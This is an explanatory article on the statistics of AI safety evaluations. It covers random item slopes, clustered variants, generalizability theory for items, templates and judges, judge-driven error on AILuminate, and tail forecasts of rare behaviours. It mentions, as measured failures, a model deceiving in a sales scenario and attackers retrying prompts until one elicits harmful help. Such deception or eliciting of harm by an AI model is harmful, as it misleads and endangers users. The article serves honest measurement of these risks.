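The data file needs one row per run. In the term `(1 + model | item)`, the `1` adds a random intercept for each item and `model` adds a random slope. With many AI models, `(1 | item) + (1 | item:model)` is easier to fit, but it assumes that all the models vary equally from item to item.

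If model A has twice model B's odds of failure on every item, A fails about 2% of the time on an item where B fails 1% of the time, and about 46% of the time on an item where B fails 30% of the time. The gap is about 1 percentage point on the first item and 16 on the second. The simple formula counts this as model-by-item variation, but the logistic model doesn't, because β₁ is the same for every item. Which description is more natural depends on the data. Because β₁ is a difference in log-odds (the logit scale), an evaluator who wants a difference in percentage points has to convert the fitted model back into failure rates and average them over the population of items.

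The largest government demonstration of this approach is NIST's publication on generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues applied logistic-type mixed models to simulated data and to results from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy close to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. These intervals were still wider than valid intervals for benchmark accuracy, so some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not in generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on assumptions about the data, such as the normal distributions above. NIST notes that evaluators can partly check these assumptions, but that mixed models are still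 uncommon in AI evaluation.

Mixed models can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. In NIST's example, a set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, scores varied a lot between questions but little between runs on the same question. On the logic problems, scores varied less between questions and more between runs, so adding runs would improve precision much more there.

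Mixed models can also handle far more complicated data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks. The AI models used 13 scaffolds, the software that lets a language model use tools and take actions. The mixed model has a separate term for how well each AI model does on each benchmark, because this variation can change a ranking even when the average effects stay the same.

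### Why the model-by-item term has to be there

If `(1 | item)` is the only random effect for items, the statistical model allows some items to be harder than others but assumes that the difference between AI models A and B, on the logit scale, is the same on every item. The analysis then ignores how that difference varies across items, which is the variation that matters most for a comparison.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, measured how often this shortcut produces false positives. They simulated experiments with 24 participants and either 12 or 24 items, generating 100,000 data sets for each size. Every item appeared in both conditions, and the conditions had no true average difference, so the analysis should have found a significant difference only 5% of the time. With random intercepts only, the rate was 44% with 12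 items and 50% with 24. With random slopes included, it was about 6%. An older method that ignored the items altogether had a rate of 14% to 18%, still lower than the intercepts-only model.

As the invented test shows, a mixed model with only a random intercept for items can do worse than a model that ignores items. The random intercept removes the items' shared difficulty from the leftover noise, which makes the analysis look more precise, but it doesn't account for how the difference between the AI models varies from item to item. In a version of the test on the percentage-point scale, the standard error would fall from the pooled 1.5 points to about 1.3, even further from the correct 4.6, and the false-positive rate would rise from 54% to about 59%.

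Barr and colleagues drew the amounts of variation in their simulations from wide ranges, so their figures don't predict the error rate of any particular study. Leaving out the slope would be harmless if the difference between two models were the same on every item, but an evaluator rarely has reason to assume this in advance. Including an unnecessary slope reduced power only slightly in the simulations.

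Readers can't tell whether a comparison generalizes to new items just from knowing that researchers "used a mixed model". Barr and colleagues found 20 articles with such models among 150 in a leading psycholinguistics journal. Six used only random intercepts, another six did not describe their random effects, and only three included all the slopes that the design called for. AI evaluations need the same check. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which compares answers across modalities and with and without web search, reports a random intercept for each prompt in all of its mixed models. That accounts for some prompts being harder than others. A claim about how search changes answers to new prompts would also need a by-prompt random slope for search.

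The software sometimes fails to find a solution for a model with many random terms. When this happens, Barr and colleagues found it better to drop the assumed correlation between intercepts and slopes, or to drop the intercept and keep the slope, than to delete the slope. Both options gave false-positive rates close to those of the full model in most of their analyses. They also advise against keeping the slope only if a preliminary test finds it significant, because a small data set may have too little power to detect real variation. Judd and colleagues broadly agree, but they would allow researchers to drop complicated interactions that they can reasonably expect to be absent.

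### When the usual interval is already right

If the evaluator runs each item once, the usual formula for a benchmark's error bar already includes the uncertainty from choosing the items, so not every ordinary error bar is too narrow.

In the invented test, a single run of a single item fails with probability 0.30, so its variance is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. About 0.06 of that comes from differences between items and 0.15 from randomness between runs. With one run on each of 2,000 separate items, the standard deviation of the scores reflects both sources of variation, and dividing it by √2,000 gives a valid standard error for the population of items. The pooled standard error of 1.5 points for the difference between A and B would then be slightly too large because it ignores the pairing, and the correct figure would be 1.3 points. The earlier pooled analysis was wrong only because its 2,000 runs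 came from 20 items.

NIST makes the same point about single scores. Dividing the standard deviation across questions by the square root of the number of questions gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but those intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which treats the questions as fixed. So a standard error on a large benchmark with one run per question may already include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Evaluators who omit that uncertainty usually do so by pooling repeated runs, counting closely related items as independent, or holding constant something they want to generalize over.

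### Related items

Benchmark builders often produce many items from one source, for example by changing the names and numbers in a math problem or asking several questions about one passage. If a safety evaluator writes 20 scenarios and makes ten superficial variants of each, the resulting 200 prompts may provide little more information than 20 scenarios would.

Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items from each source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. The variance of the average is this many times what it would be with independent items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of grade-school math problems that come in many variants. The correlation was about 0.74, so ten variants from each of 20 sources carry about as much information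 as 26 independent items.

Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much a small open model's score varied. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when all 100 problems came from different sources and 9.2 points when they came from ten sources with ten variants each. The usual 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, so it did not reflect this increase, and the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

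The problem can be much milder. Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, where differences between projects typically accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variation in outcomes. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Evaluators would have to test whether variants of a safety scenario behave more like the mathematics problems or the programming tasks, but small changes to a cover story seem closer to the mathematics problems.

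The usual correction is to use clustered standard errors, which treat the source rather than the item as the independent unit. Miller recommends them and found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, they were about three times as large as the uncorrected errors. A mixed model corrects for the same problem by including a random term for the source. Both methods need a reasonable number of sources. In Qiu's mathematics test, intervals based on resampling whole sources contained the true score only 85% of the time when there were ten sources. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained the true score, because one source gives no information about how much sources differ. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from separate data and widening the usual intervals to match, which brought coverage for the average success rate per attempt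 back to 93% or more.

### One template or one judge

A template or judge that stays the same throughout a test is an extreme case of a single source. Suppose the evaluator means the result to hold for other system prompts too, and let u be the variance of the difference between A and B from one template to another. With T templates, the formula needs a third term:

Var(D) = v/S + 2w/(SR) + u/T

With a single template, T is 1, so all of u is added to the variance of the estimated difference. If changing the template typically shifts the difference between the models by 5 points, then u is 0.0025 and the standard error in the invented test rises from 4.6 to 6.8 points. Adding items can't bring the standard error below 5 points.

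A mixed model can't estimate u from a test with one template. If the template never changes, lme4 will return an error or a meaningless number for its random effects. The evaluator must either vary the template, which divides the budget among more factors, or limit the conclusion to the template tested. Using a single judge creates the same problem, because a judge that is harsher to A than to B biases the difference in the same direction on every item. Harshness that lowers both models' scores by the same number of percentage points doesn't affect the difference.

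### Few items and rare failures

Even the correct analysis depends on an estimate of v, and 20 items provide only a rough one. If the true standard deviation of the differences is 20 points, the estimate from 20 items will usually fall between about 14 and 26. With five items, the paired test adjusts for the small sample by using a multiplier of 2.8 instead of the 2.1 used with 20 items, which leaves very wide intervals. A mixed model fitted with lme4 does not make this adjustment automatically. It may also estimate the variance of the slopes as exactly zero because the data are sparse, which reduces the model to one with intercepts only.

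Miller's methods rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that this approximation is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations of a single model's score, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Clustered standard errors did not solve the problem in small samples. The failure is clearest at extreme scores, such as when a model passes all 20 items, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has no width.

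For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that remains reasonable near 0 and 1. With no failures on 20 items run once each, both intervals extend from about zero to 16%. Neither corrects for pooling repeated runs, so the earlier warning about 2,000 failure-free responses from 20 scenarios still applies. The shortfall that Bowyer and colleagues found at 100 questions is also much smaller than the error from pooling, so an evaluator with limited time should deal with repeated runs first.

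Rare failures also make comparisons difficult. Suppose A and B both behave perfectly on 19 of 20 items, and on the last one A fails in 60% of its runs and B never does. The mean difference is 3 percentage points, and so is the standard error from the paired test. The two would still be equal if A failed in every run, because the mean difference is always exactly one standard error when a single item accounts for all of it. If A's disadvantage is the same size wherever it appears, it has to appear on at least four of the 20 items to be statistically significant. That caution is reasonable for the average over new items, but it is no reason to overlook the one item on which A fails.

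*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a statistical toolkit that the UK's AI Security Institute built around sparse data, proposes Bayesian mixed models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points as well as for larger ones. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. The prior keeps the estimates finite when an AI model never fails. The mixed models also use partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each group of items toward those for the other groups, most strongly where a group has little data.

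Their example with GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, is especially relevant to tests with repeated runs. They gave each task ten attempts and found that success rates on most tasks were either 0 or 1. In the simple formula, w is then close to zero and extra runs are almost useless. A standard logistic model fitted these results poorly. It allowed for overall differences between AI models but otherwise treated each task as equally hard for all of them. A beta-binomial model, which gives each combination of AI model, task and reasoning effort its own success probability, fitted much better. It lets a task's relative difficulty vary between AI models, much as a model-by-item term does.

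Luettgau and colleagues say that Miller's recommendations are a starting point but rest on assumptions that typical evaluations don't meet, including normally distributed data. This criticism is partly unfair, because the paired test requires the average of the differences to follow a bell curve, not the individual scores, and because they share Miller's central assumption that questions are a sample. Their stronger argument is that 20 or fewer data points may be too few for that average to follow a bell curve. However, Bayesian models don't supply the missing information. In another of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and the Bayesian model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two, with an interval wide enough to include both. Such an interval depends heavily on the prior, because two domains provide little information about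 how domains in general differ.

The toolkit's equivalence rule could also mislead a safety evaluator. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies inside the wider one. But testing a model on very few items makes its interval wide, so a small test could make almost any new model "equivalent" to its predecessor. It is safer to calculate one interval for the difference and compare it with a margin chosen in advance. In the invented test that interval extends to 16 points, so an evaluator who had set a margin of 5 points could not conclude that A is no worse than B.

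## How to divide testing effort among items, wordings, judges and runs

An evaluator who can do 2,000 runs per model might divide them among a few items or many, and might also vary the wording, the template and the judge. The best division depends on how much uncertainty the items, wordings, templates and judges each add. Educational testers face the same choice when they decide how many essay questions to set and how many graders to hire, and they have a method for making it called generalizability theory.

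### How generalizability theory works

Classical test theory describes an observed score as a true score plus a single error. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues separated that error into its sources, most fully in their 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981) quotes the book's starting point, that decision makers are "almost never interested" in a person's answer to one particular question from one particular tester. They want the person's average over all the questions and testers that would have done just as well, which Cronbach and his colleagues called the universe score.

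The method has two steps. In the first, the generalizability study or G study, researchers try out several questions and several graders, ideally with every grader marking every answer, and estimate a variance component for each source of variation and each combination of sources. The second step, the decision study or D study, can be a calculation with no new data. It projects the error of a planned test by dividing each component by the number of questions, graders or question-grader pairs that the test would average over.

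Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, works through an invented writing test. The variance between people's universe scores is 0.25. The person-by-question component, which describes how much the ranking of people changes from one essay question to another, is 0.15. The person-by-grader component is 0.04, and the leftover noise is 0.12. With three questions and two graders, the error variance is

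0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

The generalizability coefficient, G, compares this error with the differences the test is supposed to detect:

G = variance between the things compared ÷ (variance between the things compared + error variance)

Here G is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74, so about three quarters of the variation in people's average scores reflects lasting differences between them. A new test with other questions and graders would rank people in almost the same order if G were near 1, but mostly by luck if G were near 0. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for a reliable test.

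Doubling the questions to six raises G to 0.82. The term 0.04/2 stays the same, because adding questions doesn't reduce the error from graders' tendency to favor different people. The classical formula for lengthening a test predicts a higher value, 0.85, because it assumes that a longer test reduces all of the error.

G also depends on what the tester wants to conclude. If the conclusion covers only the three questions in the test, the person-by-question variance counts as a real difference between people instead of as error, and G rises from 0.74 to 0.88 on the same data. The test is no better, and as Brennan points out, the tester can no longer say what would happen with different questions. Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy differ in the same way.

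All these figures are for ranking people. A test of who reaches a fixed standard has more error, because a hard question or a harsh grader matters even if it lowers everyone's score equally. Counting these effects in Brennan's example raises the error variance from 0.09 to 0.12 and lowers the coefficient to 0.68. In safety testing, the smaller error applies to testing whether model A is safer than model B, and the larger one to testing whether A fails less than 1% of the time.

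Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, applies the theory to AI models, with G as the share of score variation that comes from real differences between them. A low G can therefore mean either that the test is noisy or that the models are very similar. In the invented test with 20 items and 100 runs per item, the error variance for a single model's score is half of the 0.00215 calculated for the difference between two models. If the true failure rates of the models being compared have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, G is 0.70. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the same test has a G of only 0.27. The standard error of the difference is therefore usually more informative for comparing two particular models.

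The textbook also warns that a benchmark can have a high overall G and still be unreliable for the strongest models. When a model passes nearly every item, the items provide very little information about it. Safety tests that most new models pass probably have the same problem.

### Dividing 2,000 runs between items and wordings

In the invented comparison of A and B, the variance between items was 0.04. Each item had only one wording, so this figure combines two things: how much the difference between the models depends on the underlying scenario, and how much it depends on the way the evaluator happened to phrase it. To separate them, the evaluator needs several wordings of at least some items. Suppose a G study attributes 0.025 to items and 0.015 to wordings within items. With S items, W wordings of each and a total of 2,000 runs per model, the variance of the estimated difference is

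Var(D) = 0.025/S + 0.015/(SW) + 0.30/2,000

The last term is the same for every design because the total number of runs doesn't change. The table gives the standard error of the difference between the models, in percentage points. The last column also includes the uncertainty from using one template throughout, assuming the difference varies across templates with a standard deviation of 5 points.

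| Items | Wordings per item | Runs per wording | Standard error | Standard error if the result should hold for other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 1 | 5 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

Each model produces 2,000 responses in each of the four designs, but the standard error for a fixed template falls by about two thirds from the first design to the last. The observed 6-point difference is therefore 1.3 standard errors from zero in the first design and 3.8 in the last.

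The second and third designs both use 100 distinct prompts, but the one with 100 separate items is clearly better. It would be better under any split between the two variances, unless items made no difference at all, because a new item changes both the item and the wording. Rewording makes sense only if it takes much less effort than writing new items. Suppose an item takes an hour to write and check, and a rewording takes five minutes. Then 20 items with five wordings each take about 27 hours and give a standard error of 3.9. In the same time, the evaluator could write about 27 items with one wording each, for a standard error of 4.1. Rewording is therefore only slightly better in this example, even though a rewording takes a twelfth as long as a new item.

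The conclusion changes if the wording matters more than the scenario. With a variance of 0.005 for items and 0.035 for wordings, 20 items with five wordings each would have a standard error of 2.7 points. That is close to the 2.3 points from 100 items, for about a quarter of the work.

With a single template, the standard error stays above 5 points no matter how many items the evaluator adds. But templates are easy to replace, and the evaluator doesn't need to run every item under every template. If the evaluator writes 20 templates and assigns each one to 20 of the 400 items, using the same template for both models on any given item, the standard error falls from 5.2 points to 1.9 with no additional runs. Similarly, in Brennan's example, using a different pair of graders for each essay question instead of the same pair throughout raises G from 0.74 to 0.76 with the same amount of grading,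 because six graders contribute instead of two.

### The limit set by a single judge

Using a single judge limits a comparison in the same way as using a single template. *Ask Which, Not How Good* measured this limit with about 350,000 judgments, in which nine judge models scored responses from 0 to 5. Most of the responses came from 42 systems (14 language models, each in three prompt configurations). The questions came from three public benchmarks of open-ended answers (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set chosen because its questions separated systems well.

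A judge may favor a particular system more than other judges do. This system-by-judge variance affects every item, so averaging over items doesn't reduce it. As the number of items grows without limit, G under one judge approaches

variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + system-by-judge variance)

The table gives this limit for two panels, along with the number of judges needed for a G of 0.8 when there are 30 items and each judge scores every response three times.

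| Source of questions | One-judge limit, panel of nine | Judges needed | One-judge limit, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The larger panel included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. *Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore takes its main result from the six current judges. With those six, a single judge can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets. The algebra implies that there is a limit, but how high it is depends heavily on which judges the evaluator would accept.

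The limit on reliability with one judge also depends on what the judge has to do. When judges scored the MT-Bench questions with that benchmark's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for some categories, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Under these instructions, reaching a G of 0.75 took either two judges with 30 items or one judge with 77. One judge could not reach 0.8 with any number of items.

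In a smaller experiment with 11 systems, asking judges which of two responses was better raised the limit to 0.986, nearly removing it. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so evaluators using this method should run each comparison in both orders.

For a fixed budget of judgments, the best design always used several judges and never had a judge score the same response twice. On the MT-Bench questions, the best use of 120 judgments per system was 30 items and four judges, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 items and ten judges.

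These benchmarks mostly measure the general quality of answers, so the numbers may not carry over to safety. A high G also doesn't mean that the judges are right, because judges who share a mistake will repeat it consistently. On a set of human-rated summaries, going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised G from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with expert opinion only rose from 0.596 to 0.710.

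### Messing's total evaluation error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the same theory, under the name "total evaluation error", to the safety benchmark AILuminate. The industry consortium MLCommons developed AILuminate to test whether models respond unsafely in 12 categories of hazard. Four models each answered 36 prompts, and Messing kept 141 of the 144 responses. Three judge models then classified these responses as safe or unsafe, using several versions of their instructions.

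About 94% of the classifications were "safe", and most of the disagreement concerned whether a refusal was adequate. Messing divided the variance of the average safety score into these shares:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | Under 0.5% |

Using three judges and three versions of their instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five versions and eight repetitions with the same three judges would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%. With the original budget, using fewer items and more judges would reduce the error by 9%.

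The small share for wording covers only the judges' instructions. Each "item" in Messing's analysis was a fixed pair of a prompt and a response, so the prompts that the tested models received were never reworded. The result is therefore not evidence that a model is equally safe however a user phrases a request. Wording also affected the judges more than the last row suggests. The 12.4% for wording-by-judge means that a new version of the instructions made some judges harsher relative to others, but these shifts largely canceled out across the panel. They would not cancel out with a single judge, which fits the earlier finding of *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* that rewording one judge's instructions could move the measured rate of harmful responses by 20 points.

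The 43.8% for the choice of judge also applies to the level of a score, not to a comparison between models, because a judge who is equally strict with every model hardly affects the difference between two of them. The relevant quantity for comparisons is the system-by-judge variance in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. Messing's analysis does not separate this variance from the other disagreements about individual responses.

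On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the results were almost the reverse. MMLU has an answer key and no judge, so here Messing varied the prompts given to the tested models. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance, item-by-model variation for 10.5%, and all the wording terms together for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. The wordings were careful paraphrases that kept the task and answer format the same, so these results don't cover larger changes to a prompt.

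Messing then used the MMLU estimates to plan tests at several budgets and compared the results with the answer key. Running every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of the planned design. Running each question once did better until all the available questions had been used, after which the error stopped falling. The planned design also started by adding questions, but it added wordings when the questions ran out, and at large budgets its error was about half that of running each question once.

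A third analysis used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. Planning the use of judges the same way raised the judges' agreement with these votes by 5.5 percentage points. The usual 95% intervals also became less trustworthy as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a value that still depended on the choice of judge and wording.

### When a different source dominates

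Messing suggests that items matter most when a test has verifiable answers, and judges when the verdict is a matter of opinion, but adds that this needs broader evidence. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which the interviewers were the important source of variation. Two interviewers questioned 20 disaster survivors, and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety from the interviews. G was only 0.56, mainly because the interviewers obtained different information from the same people. By the D-study formula, using four interviewers and one rater would raise G to 0.62, while using one interviewer and four raters would lower it to 0.45.

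Sometimes the things an evaluator can easily change account for little of the error. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the students learned. The choice of model and prompt together explained only 15% of the error. The models tended to make the same mistakes, and combining their ratings reduced the agreement with student learning. For an evaluator who plans to average several judges, shared mistakes are a more serious problem than a low G, because a G study can't detect them.

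The shares also depend on the size of the test. Messing's 43.8% for the choice of judge comes from a design with 141 items, enough to average out much of the variation between items. With the same variance components and only 20 items, the judge's share would fall to roughly 13% and the items' share would rise above 40%. An evaluator with a small set of scenarios who copied Messing's emphasis on judges might therefore spend too much on judges and too little on items. The shares also depend on which judges are on the panel. In an earlier version of the analysis, replacing the original judges with three frontier models raised the item-by-judge share of the total variance from 23.8% to 60.6%.

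Running a small pilot is therefore safer than borrowing another test's percentages. Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings and five runs, which makes 450 responses for one model and one judge. Messing also recommends using a second judge on some of the items to estimate disagreement between judges. The pilot should vary whatever the evaluator wants to generalize over. A comparison of models A and B should run both on the same items, wordings and templates. If the claim is about requests from users, the pilot should reword those requests as well as the judge's instructions.

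A pilot of this size can show which source of variation is largest, but it won't measure each one precisely. Shavelson and Webb call the estimated variance components the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory because they are unstable in samples of the usual size. For example, if the true standard deviation between templates is 5 points, an estimate from three templates could easily be anywhere from about 1 point to nearly 10, even with unlimited runs. An estimate near zero from such a pilot is a poor reason to go back to a single template, especially when spreading the items over 20 templates takes little extra work.

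## The case for fixed test sets and deliberately hard prompts

Treating prompts as a sample makes sense only if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about a population of prompts. Many evaluators instead want to know whether a model still fails on a particular list of prompts, or to find the worst thing anyone can get it to do. A fixed or deliberately hard set can suit these purposes better than a random one, but it gives much weaker support for claiming that one model is safer than another.

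### Results on a named set

A developer that updates a model every few weeks needs to know whether an update has brought back an old problem. The usual check is a regression test, which runs the same prompts on every version. If deception in a known sales scenario rises from 5 to 60 of 100 runs, something has gone wrong, and the developer can act on it without a general account of how models behave in sales scenarios. An agreed standard also uses fixed prompts, so every developer faces the same list, nobody can choose easy prompts, and anyone with access to the models can repeat the test.

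For these purposes, benchmark accuracy is the right quantity to report, with its narrower interval. In the invented comparison with 20 items and 100 runs per item, A failed 6 percentage points more often than B. The standard error of that difference was 4.6 points for new items of the same kind, but it is only 1.2 points for those 20 items, because the variance between items no longer contributes. The interval runs from about 4 to 8 points, so A is clearly worse than B on those items.

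Fixed sets can also be small, which helps when each prompt takes a lot of computation to test. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) argues for larger datasets but concedes that some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of model computations per prompt. Small sets let researchers with modest budgets test ideas quickly, and 50 prompts may be enough when the effect is large.

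One objection is that results on a named test set are comparable only if everything else in the test stays the same, and often it doesn't. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts from larger public datasets, sometimes to focus on harder ones, and note that many papers barely document how the prompts were selected. Two papers that name the same dataset may therefore have used different prompts.

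The judge can also change the result. On StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests, an automated judge counted about 274 proper refusals from OpenAI's o1 and about 247 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Beyer and colleagues estimated these counts from a published chart. When people checked the responses, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Their significance test was designed for separate samples, so it may miss a small difference between models given the same prompts. Even so, most of o1's apparent advantage had come from the judge. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's broader finding sound, because it also rested on larger internal datasets.

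### Test materials that nobody drew at random

In 1976, Wike and Church objected to Clark's argument because psychologists almost never sample the words they test at random. The formulas for a random factor assume random sampling, so applying them to a hand-picked list doesn't justify generalizing to the whole language. People who build safety evaluations commonly write the items themselves, so the same objection applies. On this view, fitting a mixed model to the results doesn't justify generalizing to untested prompts.

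Experimenters can also deal with differences between words by matching, which means choosing nouns and verbs that are similar in properties such as length and frequency. Another method is counterbalancing, where every word appears in every condition. Half of the participants might read list 1 in a quiet room and list 2 in a noisy one, while the other half do the reverse. If list 1 happens to be harder, it slows reading equally in both conditions. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argue that in many such designs the ordinary test across participants, F1, is already correct and a separate analysis of the items is unnecessary. Schuurman summarizes the advice by saying that F1 is sufficient after careful matching or counterbalancing, and that min F′ is needed when neither is possible or the researcher isn't sure it was done well.

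Wike and Church's objection is a good reason to distrust broad claims from hand-picked items, but it doesn't justify putting the narrower interval around those claims. If an evaluator can't say how the prompts relate to any population, the honest options are to report the result for the list alone or to treat the wider interval as a rough minimum for the uncertainty.

A well-chosen set can, however, represent a population better than a random sample of the same size. Beyer and colleagues cite research in which 100 carefully selected questions closely reproduced models' scores on the more than 15,000 questions of MMLU. Those researchers could check their selection against the full set, but nobody has a full set of the situations in which a model might deceive someone.

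Psychological Statistics' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a statistician's blog post, argues that matched designs only partly solve the problem, because restricting the materials also restricts the pool to which the result applies. If an evaluator makes sales and medical scenarios comparable by using only short, polite requests, the comparison covers only short, polite requests.

When two AI models answer the same prompts, the comparison is fully counterbalanced, but the difference between the models can still vary from prompt to prompt. Psychology experiments have an equivalent problem. *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, 2003) discusses counterbalanced experiments where only some of the items show the effect. Whether the by-participant test (F1) is enough there again depends on whether the claim is only about the tested items or also about others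 like them.

### One failure as a counterexample

If a developer claims that a model never helps with a certain kind of weapon, one reproducible case of such help disproves the claim. It doesn't matter how the evaluator found the prompt, or whether any ordinary user would write it. Psychological Statistics likewise allows that, in psychology, a single stimulus can be a counterexample to a claim that something is always true.

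Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç defended a similar approach in *There is no generalizability crisis*, a commentary on Yarkoni's paper. They objected that nobody can define the universe of possible tests from which Yarkoni wants researchers to sample. The falsificationist alternative is to test a claim severely, by choosing a test that the claim would probably fail if it were false. Fifty prompts that have defeated other well-defended models test the claim "this model never does X" much more severely than 500 everyday requests do, and passing them is more impressive.

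This argument is strong within its limits, but even a counterexample needs checking. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. An evaluator who collects 200 harmless responses while trying to break a model has an 87% chance of getting at least one false alarm. Beyer and colleagues warn that attacks with many attempts benefit from such errors, and recommend that people read the flagged responses. The evaluator should also rerun the prompt, since a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs should be handled differently from one that occurs half the time.

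The larger difficulty is that a single failure can't refute the claim that "model A is safer than model B". Most models fail on something, so finding one counterexample for each doesn't show which is safer. Counting counterexamples doesn't help much either, because the count depends on where the evaluator looked and for how long. To say that A fails less often, the evaluator has to specify the population of prompts being compared. The same is true of a rating such as "very low risk", which is compatible with some failures and depends on how common and how serious they are.

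### When attackers choose the prompts

An average over typical prompts can seem irrelevant to security, because someone who wants dangerous information will try many prompts, keep the one that works and perhaps publish it. A model that fails on one prompt in 100,000 has an excellent average but is still unsafe once an attacker has found that prompt. On this argument, evaluators should estimate the worst case.

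Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to make such forecasts from a modest number of test prompts, called queries. They start from a query's elicitation probability, p, the probability that one sampled response shows the unwanted behavior. A query that produces 100 refusals in 100 runs may still have a p of 0.001. p is therefore more informative than a record of passes and failures, because an evaluator can see how close the riskiest queries are to eliciting the behavior before any of them does.

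The next step is to ask how the riskiest queries get worse as their number grows. Let p(n) be the value that only one query in n exceeds, so that a batch of n queries should contain about one query at least that risky. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values of many kinds of random quantity follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one known as the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is roughly a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. Setting that share to 1/n gives the forecast:

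ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. Along this line, −log p(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.001. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. It should fall by the same factor at each further tenfold step, to 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. A batch of 100,000 queries should therefore contain one with a p of about 0.02, which succeeds about 2% of the time, although no query in the test succeeded more than about 0.1% of the time. This forecast is sensitive to luck in the test. If the riskiest query had measured 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast would be about 6%.

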